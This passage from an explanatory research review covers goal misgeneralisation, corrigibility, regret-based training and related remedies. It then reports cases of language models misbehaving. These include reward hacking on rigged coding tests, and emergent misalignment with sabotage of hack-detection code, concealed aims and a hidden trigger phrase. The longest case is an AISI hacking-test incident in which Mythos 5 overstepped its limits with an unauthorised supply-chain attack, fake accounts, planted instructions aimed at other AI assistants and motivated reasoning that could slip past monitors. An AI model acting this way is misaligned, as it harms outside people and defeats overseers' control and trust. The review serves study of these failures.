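If true value rises before it falls, a designer may not need a perfect goal, because stopping the agent in time could be enough. Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell because harm may be delayed or have an unrelated cause.

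Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers can do better under stronger assumptions. The designers repeatedly give the agent a new proxy made of the most and least sensitive features, and have it hold the rest constant. Each round moves resources to where they do the most good, and the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its contribution to true value, which would leave a designer with little need for a proxy.

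In their analysis, a well-chosen proxy is reliable only within some distance of the current state, so somebody must update the agent's goal before the agent leaves that region. The distance the agent covers between updates is its speed multiplied by the time between them. An agent that becomes able to change the world ten times as fast therefore needs correcting ten times as often.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation directly, such as quantilisers. A quantiliser ranks its options by its goal, then picks at random from, say, the top tenth. It would then choose any given option at most ten times as often as someone picking at random from all of them. If 0.1 per cent of options are disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most 1 per cent, even if the agent ranks all the disastrous options at the top.

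This protection weakens with repetition. If each choice has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent choices is 63 per cent. The agent also gives up most of the benefit of its best options. And if new abilities make a larger share of its options disastrous, the upper limit on the chance of disaster rises in proportion, so a setting that was safe for a weaker agent may be unsafe for a stronger one.

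Limiting divergence is less effective than it sounds. When Gao and colleagues penalised language models for moving away from their original answers, the proxy score was higher at any given divergence, but the gold-standard score did not measurably improve.

### An agent that accepts correction

Overseers can stop an agent or change its goal only if the agent allows it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down and does not try to evade their control. Some think even imperfect corrigibility would keep an agent safe as its abilities grow.

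The researcher Paul Christiano made the original argument, which *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes. An agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and later agents may add to it. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own idea of them is slightly wrong, because it knows the overseer would want this. Errors should then shrink from one generation to the next. The usual image is a basin of attraction, like a bowl where a ball rolls back to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.

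The same reasoning might apply to a single agent that is becoming more able. Suppose it has learned a proxy for corrigibility that would go badly wrong if a very powerful agent pursued it. The agent notices that it could be more helpful if it had more computers or greater intelligence. But even its imperfect corrigibility is enough for it to recognise that its overseers would not want it to acquire these without permission, so it doesn't try to. It therefore never reaches the situations in which its proxy and true corrigibility would lead to different actions. Imperfect kindness would not restrain an agent in this way, because an agent that wanted to be kind in a slightly wrong way would have a reason to gain as much power as it could.

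The proxy would be robust in the sense used here because it keeps the agent within the range where the proxy works, so the proxy's behaviour outside that range would not matter. The idea is attractive because it requires much less of training than getting the goal exactly right.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about how engineers improve AI designs. They test a system, work out what is wrong and design a fix, and they need the system to be corrigible so that it does not interfere. The weakness of the image is that a ball in a basin rolls back by itself, while engineers have to notice a fault and know how to repair it. A corrigible agent lets them make repairs but does not give them that knowledge. If the agent's proposals are too complicated for them to follow, they may approve changes that make it worse.

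Critics also doubt that the stable region is large. One sceptic cites mathematical results on the difficulty of combining corrigibility with coherent goals, and expects that an agent would have to meet several demanding conditions at once to stay in the region. Proxies that lead away from corrigibility don't have to meet these conditions, so they could be far more numerous. Another researcher proposed a formal definition of corrigibility but later concluded that it would reward an agent for becoming incorrigible and taking over the world. It is optimistic to expect training to reach the stable region by luck if a carefully written definition can fail this badly.

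A related argument is that an agent can change in many directions, and the basin is stable only if errors shrink in all of them. If each of a million directions has some chance of being an exception, it seems very unlikely that none is. The reply is that learning does not move an agent in every direction. Most changes to a network make it work worse, so training and self-improvement probably follow a small number of paths, and the basin has to be stable only along those. It could be wide in some directions and very narrow in others.

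An agent that refuses to extend its own abilities is less useful for the hardest tasks, so its owners may train the reluctance out of it or give it permission too readily. Supporters of this reluctance correctly answer that AI systems can be very useful without improving themselves. But people can still build more capable successors, and those must keep the trait too.

Nobody in this dispute has measured how large the basin is. A tester can look for the predicted behaviour by giving an agent chances to gain access, resources or skills that would help with its task but that its overseers have not approved. An agent that takes them is already outside the basin, but one that declines may be inside it or may not yet be capable enough to see what it would gain, so the tester needs to repeat the test each time the agent's abilities increase.

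## Changing the training so that the proxy no longer suffices

Once a tester has found a proxy that fails within the expected range, the designer can add training situations in which pursuing it earns too little reward. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels did this for the proxy "go right". But this method requires the designer to know about the proxy already. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether training can find such situations by itself, by looking for those in which the agent's reward falls furthest below the most it could have earned.

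### How a proxy survives ordinary training

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of situations. It rarely reaches that maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may return any policy whose average is within a tolerance ε of the best. Results here range from 0 to 1. As before, α and β are the shares of separating situations in training and in use. In every separating situation, a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly yet lose more than C as measured by the target.

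Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, training may return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than β × C on average in use. The proof constructs a policy that always follows the proxy. Where the proxy and target agree, this policy also gets the best result by the target. In separating situations, it follows the proxy in a way that loses more than C. It can't lose more than 1 in any situation, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of situations.

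For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance, and more than 0.8 in use.

Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the theorem shows only what training may return, not what it will return. The policy's training loss is more than α × C, so ordinary training must reject it once α × C reaches the tolerance ε, which here happens at α = 0.025. A designer can meet this condition by adding separating situations or by training longer to reduce ε.

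### Minimising the largest regret

Another option is to judge a policy by its worst situation instead of its average. Training then looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

maximum over all situations s of (regret of π in s)

This criterion is known as minimax regret. In the example, the proxy-following policy has a regret above 0.8 in every separating situation, so its maximum regret is above 0.8 however small α is. A policy that can see which situation it is in could do perfectly in all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. If training gets within 0.02 of that, it rules out the proxy-following policy, and the resulting policy has a regret of at most 0.02 in every situation and therefore in any mix of situations that occurs in use.

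Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. A policy that stays within ε of the best result under every possible mix has a largest regret of at most ε. The criterion therefore suits a designer who can't predict how the mix will change.

The guarantee weakens if the search for bad situations is imperfect. If the search only finds situations whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.07. The guarantee can weaken much more if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent can't tell which. Even the best policy then has a regret of 0.5 in one of the two cases, so reducing regret below 0.5 elsewhere no longer improves the score. Training could therefore leave in place a proxy that has a regret of 0.4 in other situations. A refined rule that goes on to reduce regret in those situations could address this.

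Training for the highest reward in the worst situation can fail because the worst situation may be impossible to solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in mazes, the program choosing the levels usually filled about 80 per cent of its store with mazes where walls cut the agent off from the cheese, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes. The agents learned so little that they failed even in ordinary mazes. Using regret instead avoids this problem because regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

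### Experiments in three mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small worlds based on the games of Langosco and colleagues. Each is a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls.

| World | Usual training level | Separating level | Separating levels needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
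| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained agents with none at all and with nothing else. Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mix. In the two regret-based methods, a second program chose levels on which the agent's regret seemed high:

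- **Prioritised level replay** samples levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret in a store. The agent trains on levels from the store.
- **ACCEL** also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions if regret on them is high. In the main experiments, an edit could copy a separating level with variations but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

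Each method ran with two ways of measuring regret. One used the exact best possible result, which is feasible to compute in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The other estimated it as the highest reward the agent had earned in that level.

In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were separating, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. The other combinations needed a larger share, because a program can't make separating levels more frequent until it has found some. When the researchers allowed ACCEL's edits to create separating levels, ACCEL could succeed even if the original mix had none. However, when the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents failed to collect it in certain places.

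Agents that failed these tests still performed well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on separating ones, so they had kept their skills.

Longer training was a weak substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish world, when 0.1 per cent of levels were separating levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. Regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps because the program had to try out extra levels, but this was still much less time than training for seven times as many steps.

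The low figure for the dish world also depends on what the agent could easily perceive. Its input showed the dish in six separate layers and the cheese in one. With one layer for each, ordinary training worked fairly well even when levels that separated the two were rare. Adding layers for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail. The regret-based methods were hardly affected. They choose levels by the reward the agent loses, which doesn't depend on how prominent the proxy is.

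### When nobody knows the best possible result

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's best past result. Suppose an agent could earn 3 points in a level by opening three chests, but it spends so long collecting keys that it has never earned more than 1. If it now averages 0.9, the estimated regret is 0.1, while the true regret is 2.1. ACCEL therefore discards the level as nearly mastered, although the agent needs to train on levels like it. The agent was especially unlikely to earn a high reward by chance in separating levels, because these had so few chests. ACCEL's ability to edit levels made the problem worse by giving the misleading estimates more influence over which levels the agent trained on.

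Estimates can also be too high. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that training may concentrate on tasks where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from the agent's own running prediction of its reward. If the prediction reaches 0.8 during an attempt but the agent ends up with 0.2, the level probably offered at least 0.8, so regret is about 0.6. In mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way and the agent has to fetch a key, level replay did very badly with two common estimates, one of them based on the best past result. With the new estimate, it outperformed every established method in the comparison.

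The new method may not solve the problem of proxies. To keep out impossible levels, it gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. If an agent always missed the coin when it was moved, the method would therefore ignore the levels with a moved coin. The estimate based on past results has the same flaw, because an agent that has always earned nothing on a level appears to have no regret there. Both methods need the agent to reach the target by accident occasionally. Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve the mazes and did not test for goal misgeneralisation.

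### Asking a mentor

A designer could leave the proxy in place and let the agent ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and another, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and the mentor chose its next move whenever the agent seemed unsure. The researchers judged the agent's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its possible moves. For example, it might ask for help if the probability of its most likely move was unusually low compared with training.

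Help improved the results under every rule tested, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and hardly ever when it came to the coin. This is a basic difficulty with using uncertainty to detect a wrong goal. An agent that is competently going right has no reason to be unsure what to do next, though one whose skills are failing may well be.

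Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help when an anomaly detector found something unusual, either in the screen image or in the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, but no better than asking at random moments, which spread the help throughout the level.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a controller on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Given the screen image, it asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal representation, it asked less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent), and tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent does not represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies only on the agent's internal state could detect that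 the coin has moved. But Langosco and colleagues' agent reached visible coins more often than invisible ones, so some agents may represent the coin weakly.

The difficulty extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and their results fell well short of the best possible. To choose between rules before the real mentor was available, the researchers ran a rehearsal in which the trained agent acted as the mentor and a copy trained on fewer tasks acted as the novice. Such a novice mostly lacks skill, so the rehearsal resembles capability failure more than a wrong goal.

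The theory is more encouraging. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that does nearly as well as its mentor while gradually becoming self-sufficient, even if some mistakes are irreversible. It assumes that the agent can measure how similar a new state is to those it has seen, and that its knowledge carries over between similar states. But a level with a moved coin may differ from a familiar one by only a few pixels, so an agent with a crude measure of similarity would treat it as familiar and not ask for help.

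### Feedback from a language model

A language model could do some of the supervision during training. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a maze agent with the cheese somewhere in a region around the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region. Two-thirds of the way through training, they paused and brought in GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model:

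1. They showed it records of the agent's runs and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of queries, it pointed out that the agent could be confusing the cheese with its location.
2. They created mazes with the cheese anywhere and recorded 158 of the agent's runs there.
3. They asked the language model which run was better in each of 1,800 pairs. They asked twice, swapping the order, because it tended to favour whichever run came second.
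4. They trained a reward model on its answers.
5. They resumed training in the original mazes, with the reward model providing the reward.

The agent did better in mazes with moved cheese for seven of the region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It didn't improve at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place, because in the last step it trained only in the old mazes. It could learn from the new reward to prefer the cheese to the corner only if the two were sometimes apart in those mazes. Training in the new mazes would have been more direct, but Nait El Barj and Sautory wanted a method for designers who can't alter the training environment or have no reward function for the new situations.

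The language model solved only 10 per cent of the mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. But it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese in 77 per cent of cases, when guessing would have been right half the time. Today's models are far more capable, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them, which suggests that a supervisor need not be able to do a task to judge it. However, the researchers had told the model that the cheese was the goal. A supervisor that had to infer the goal from the same training runs could make the same mistake as the agent.

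### Training against many requirements

Minimax regret compares an agent's performance with the best possible result, which may be unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead compare it with thresholds that people set. In their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement consists of a loss, a mix of situations and the highest acceptable average loss. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of learning from examples.) For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary roads and another only rare hazards. The aim is to violate as few requirements as possible. Once the car drives well enough on ordinary roads, driving even better there doesn't reduce the number of violations, so it can't make up for hitting obstacles.

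They propose a training method that works as follows:

1. Give all n requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of their losses.
3. On fresh examples, measure v for each requirement, which is the model's loss minus the acceptable loss.
4. Multiply each requirement's weight by e^(ηv), where η sets the size of the adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
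5. Repeat from the second step, and in use pick one of the trained models at random each time.

Requirements that the models keep failing gain weight, much as level replay gives more training to levels with high regret. The method is guaranteed to satisfy all the training requirements under two assumptions. Some single model must be able to meet every requirement with a margin γ to spare, and each round of training must come within ξ of the best possible weighted loss, where ξ is smaller than γ. With ρ = γ − ξ, a sufficient number of rounds is

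32 × log((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. Fewer might do in practice, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give only theory and no experiments. The guarantee also applies to the average over the trained models, so an individual model may still violate a requirement.

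Their method for checking a finished model needs much less data. The tester draws new requirements at random and accepts the model only if it passes all of them. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and the tester wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a model that violates more than 5 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1. Then 120 requirements with 35 examples each are enough.

This check is only as good as the collection of requirements. If the coin is on the right in all of them, an agent that goes right will pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could write requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might share the learner's blind spots. They also leave open when success on the training requirements will carry over to new ones.

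### What the remedies take for granted

| Remedy | Where separating situations come from | Who supplies the right answer in them | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | A simulator or level generator | The training reward | A good estimate of the best possible result |
| Asking a mentor | They arise in use | The mentor | A way to notice them before the mistake |
| Language-model feedback | New mazes for the agent to try | The language model | Some difference between proxy and target in the original training |
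| Many requirements | The collection of requirements | Whoever writes the losses and thresholds | A model that can meet them all with room to spare |

The three remedies that act during training all require separating situations. The designer needn't know which situations these are, but the generator must be able to produce them. If a maze generator can move the cheese but never adds another yellow object, an agent that seeks yellow things has no regret in any level, and even a perfect search will find nothing wrong. Friedl and colleagues' lemma describes this limit. A mentor can still help in that case if something prompts the agent to ask and its mistakes before then are not too serious.

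Someone must also reward the agent correctly in separating situations, and errors there matter more in regret-based training. A wrong reward in one level in 10,000 will hardly affect ordinary training. But a program that searches for high regret may find those levels and train the agent on them repeatedly, because an agent that behaves as the designer intended appears to be failing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in separating levels and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. They suggest developing methods that treat the target as uncertain there and encourage safe behaviour. Designers can also inspect the levels that the search selects most often. The store in these experiments held 4,096 levels, few enough for people to check a good sample by hand.

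## Applying the method to language models

A maze agent starts with random weights and learns from a single reward, so a designer can usually trace its proxies to the levels it trained on. A language model has already learned a great deal before it receives any reward. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen material, such as good answers to users' questions. After that, they usually apply reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from people's ratings, reward models or automatic checks.

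Pretraining gives the model concepts of honesty and harm before any reward depends on them. It also gives it concepts of graders, exams and cheating, so many proxies are available as early as the target. Later training stages may each reward something different, and a goal from one stage may survive into the next, as early goals did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

A pretrained language model can continue a text as many different characters, from a careful doctor to a film villain. Later training makes it usually adopt one character, a helpful assistant. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour by changing which character it adopts, a mechanism with no obvious counterpart in a maze agent.

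A language model may behave badly because its reward was misspecified, because it learned a proxy goal, or because it adopted a different character. A change of character may be the cause if the bad behaviour spreads to situations that have little to do with the training tasks. A researcher can test for this by keeping the trained behaviour the same and changing what it implies about whoever does it, for example by giving the model permission to do it.

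### Candidate proxies and situations that separate them

The table lists five goals that could earn a language model high reward without being what its designers want.

| Candidate proxy | Why training might produce it | Separating situation |
|---|---|---|
| Rater approval | People's ratings determine the reward | A user is confidently wrong, and the right answer will disappoint them |
| Passing the tests | Automatic tests determine the reward | The tests contain an error, so no correct program can pass |
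| Completing the task | Reward comes only for a finished task | Every permitted route fails, and a forbidden one is open |
| Appearing honest | Raters can penalise only the lies they notice | The model has made a mistake that the user cannot discover |
| Reward itself | Every other goal in the table leads to it | The model learns that the grader favours an answer the user does not want |

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses the separating situation for "passing the tests" as a training environment. The environment contains 103 coding problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. A model can still pass by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. These are reward hacks, actions that earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. The same problems would be easy to mark if they were used as an evaluation, because a model that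 passes must have cheated.

Cheating of this general kind is common in current models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in *Updates on AISI's work*.

A model that cheats on a test could be trying to pass the test, finish the task or obtain reward. To separate these goals, a tester could tell the model that nobody will record the result, or offer it a high score for leaving the task unfinished. Which goal the model has affects how dangerous the proxy is. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers reward-seeking the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that developers could easily satisfy. If a model wants a high score from a grader, the paper proposes that developers give it that score, without changing the weights of the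 model in use, as long as nobody catches the model behaving dangerously. This would make the proxy similar to the satiable drives discussed earlier, but it would not work on a model that always wants a higher score than it has.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught a pretrained Anthropic model about reward hacks, using either documents or prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the hacks worked.

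The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also developed harmful behaviours that the training had not rewarded. It began to cooperate with malicious people and to reason about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its answers included reasoning about how to seem well behaved while hiding other aims.

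The cheating is a clear case of misspecified reward, because it scored well in training. The sabotage is harder to classify. A model that had learned to seek reward might weaken a tool for detecting hacks, but reward seeking would not explain why the model helped malicious strangers.

The best evidence that the model's character changed comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who added a line to its instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable during training. The model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the hacks were the same, so neither can explain the difference. That drop makes more sense if the model was learning what kind of assistant it was. An assistant that cheats against its developers' wishes is likely to do other bad things, but there is less reason to expect that of one that is only following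 instructions when it cheats.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar effect without any reinforcement learning, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. For instance, it recommended dangerous actions and said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

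The broad effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant wrote the same sort of code. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model then behaved badly elsewhere only when the prompt contained the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

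A change of character again fits this result best, though the model still answered most questions normally, so it did not behave like a villain consistently. The result doesn't look much like a learned proxy, because a goal of writing insecure code has no bearing on whether AI should enslave anyone. It is also not reward misspecification in the usual sense, since the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately.

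Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes of emergent misalignment by comparing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shift in activations on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on unrelated evaluation prompts. Narrow training thus seems to push the activations in a direction that also affects the model's answers to other questions.

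They also varied the learning schedule, hoping to find a version of the model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, but they found no strong cases. The damage varied across questions, and the original model's activations on a question helped to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. A tester may therefore be able to work out in advance which questions to ask. Because the damage varied, a figure such as 20 per cent depends heavily on the choice of questions.

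### A model that attacked a real software project

The most detailed investigation of a single failure concerns Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In July 2026, UK AISI was running a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit their use in hacking were off. In 10 of 122 runs across several models, AISI found that an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

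In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the real target might install. It submitted a malicious change to a stranger's project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

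Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistakenly believed that they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by changing what the model knew.

#### What the investigators varied

Models on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, a process known as compaction. This gave the investigators a convenient place to intervene:

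1. They summarised the original run up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones.
2. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
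4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

The experiment tested each model 25 times at each of nine numbers of clarifications, for 225 runs per model. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The investigators then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent.

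A direct prohibition therefore restrained the model far more than facts that implied the same conclusion. One would expect this of an agent that aims to complete its task and treats the rules as part of it, but gives little independent weight to harm. However, the prohibition was in a summary of the model's own earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions more often come from the developer or user, and a model might follow those more reliably.

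Other models showed the same gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

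An interview is therefore a poor test of a language model's goals. It shows that the model can recognise the harm, but a tester also has to see what the model does during a difficult task.

#### Reasons that all pointed the same way

The investigators could also read the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about real harm.

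When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be real, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. In 12 per cent of answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

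Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The investigators also questioned the model after every turn in the runs with 16 clarifications. As the task went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence had not shifted toward that conclusion. They conclude that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion would allow it to finish the task.

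The one-sidedness of the errors is limited evidence that the model's wish to complete the task caused them, because someone who sincerely but wrongly believed in the simulation would also make errors mostly in its favour. A better test would be to give the model a task it can complete only if the maintainer is real. If the model then made bad arguments that the maintainer was real, the wish to complete the task would be the likely cause. If its bad arguments still favoured a simulation, the model would be too ready to believe in one.

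Motivated reasoning also makes a model harder to monitor. In a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

#### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the investigators created 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each named a permitted target and started with a summary of failed attempts. They ran each challenge several times per model and recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

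| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
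| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column may matter more than the middle one for judging how a model will behave as its abilities grow. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected to fail, so a more able model with the same goals might go ahead. Opus 5 attacked occasionally but usually stopped because the target was out of bounds. These are the models' own stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since the model reached its working text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

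The newest models are also harder to test. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that the results of its actions were fabricated. This may have made it attack more readily, although the attacks were still outside its instructions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as the answer. When its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked less often but did not stop.

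Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2 per cent of runs. Its successors suspected this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the fall in the attack rate from 60 per cent to almost nothing reflects better goals or better detection of tests.

#### The explanations that remain

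Mythos 5 attacked even under conditions in which it answered correctly when asked about the facts, so an honest mistake about them cannot fully explain the attack. The misleading summary cannot fully explain it either, because the attack continued after the investigators corrected the summary. The model may have recognised the replays as simulations, but it rarely said so, and it had also attacked in the original run, when the maintainer was real.

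Järviniemi and colleagues propose that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, if acting on those conclusions helped them complete tasks. They also suggest that alignment training may have generalised well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Both explanations could be true. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed something like the second. After safety training on ordinary conversations, their cheating model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

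"Completing the task" is therefore the strongest candidate for a proxy here, but it is unclear whether it is a learned proxy or the result of a misspecified reward. AISI could not settle this because it did not know whether similar shortcuts had earned reward in Anthropic's training. A change to a malicious character seems less likely, because the model tried so hard to justify its actions as harmless.

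Such incidents still appear to be rare among models' recorded runs. Anthropic searched its records after four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although the models were connected to the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second scan of these found no other case as serious as those four. But those incidents differ from AISI's replays, in which the model had accurate information and did not act on it.

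### Whether a known concept can become the goal

There is an argument that language models should be easier to align than the comparison with evolution suggests. Unlike early humans, who had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, a language model has the concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before its developers start rewarding those qualities. Training then only has to connect these concepts to the model's behaviour, which should be easier than creating new ones.

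In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, claims only that early understanding makes it more likely that human concepts will shape a model's motives. Carlsmith adds as evidence that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. People who count strange behaviour by AI systems as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which the systems behave well.

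The usual reply is that an agent can understand a concept without caring about it. Carlsmith quotes the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". A genie may understand what its master meant by a wish and still grant it in a way that ruins the master. Similarly, early humans could count their grandchildren without making grandchildren their main aim in life.

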